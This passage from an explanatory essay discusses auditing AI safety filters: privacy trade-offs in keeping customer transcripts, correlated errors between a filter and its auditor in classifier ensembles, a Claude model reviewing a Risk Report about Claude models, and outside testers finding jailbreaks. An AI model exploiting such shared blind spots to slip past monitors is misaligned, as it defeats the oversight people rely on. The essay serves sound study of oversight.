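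Privacy is a stronger objection, particularly to keeping raw records of customers' conversations. A company can reduce the intrusion by having a model search the records first, as Anthropic did, so that people read very few of them. It can also delete old records and keep only counts and a small random sample, but this limits how far back an auditor can go. If Anthropic had kept the contractors' transcripts for only 30 days, it could have checked about a tenth of the affected traffic.

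The hardest problem to fix is an auditor who shares the filter's assumptions. Two checks that each miss 10% of events together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same events. In the MOOD experiments, Feng and colleagues combined five classifiers and used the highest score, hoping that at least one would detect an unfamiliar failure. The combination did slightly worse than a single classifier because the five nearly always agreed. An auditor can test for this overlap by running the second check on the planted cases that the filter missed and counting how many it catches.

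Using a company's own model as the auditor carries the same risk. Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal documents, staff messages and code, and asked it whether the draft Risk Report was misleading. Its review, completed in 24 minutes, called the draft largely faithful but described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticised the company for completely redacting an informative incident. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, so the exercise was worth doing. But as the review noted, a Claude model was assessing a report about Claude models. It would probably share any blind spot that came from their common training.

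Outsiders are more likely to make different mistakes. thezvi concludes from the Risk Report that the UK's AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks in Anthropic's models than the company's other methods are. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review of the Risk Reports but has not yet done so.
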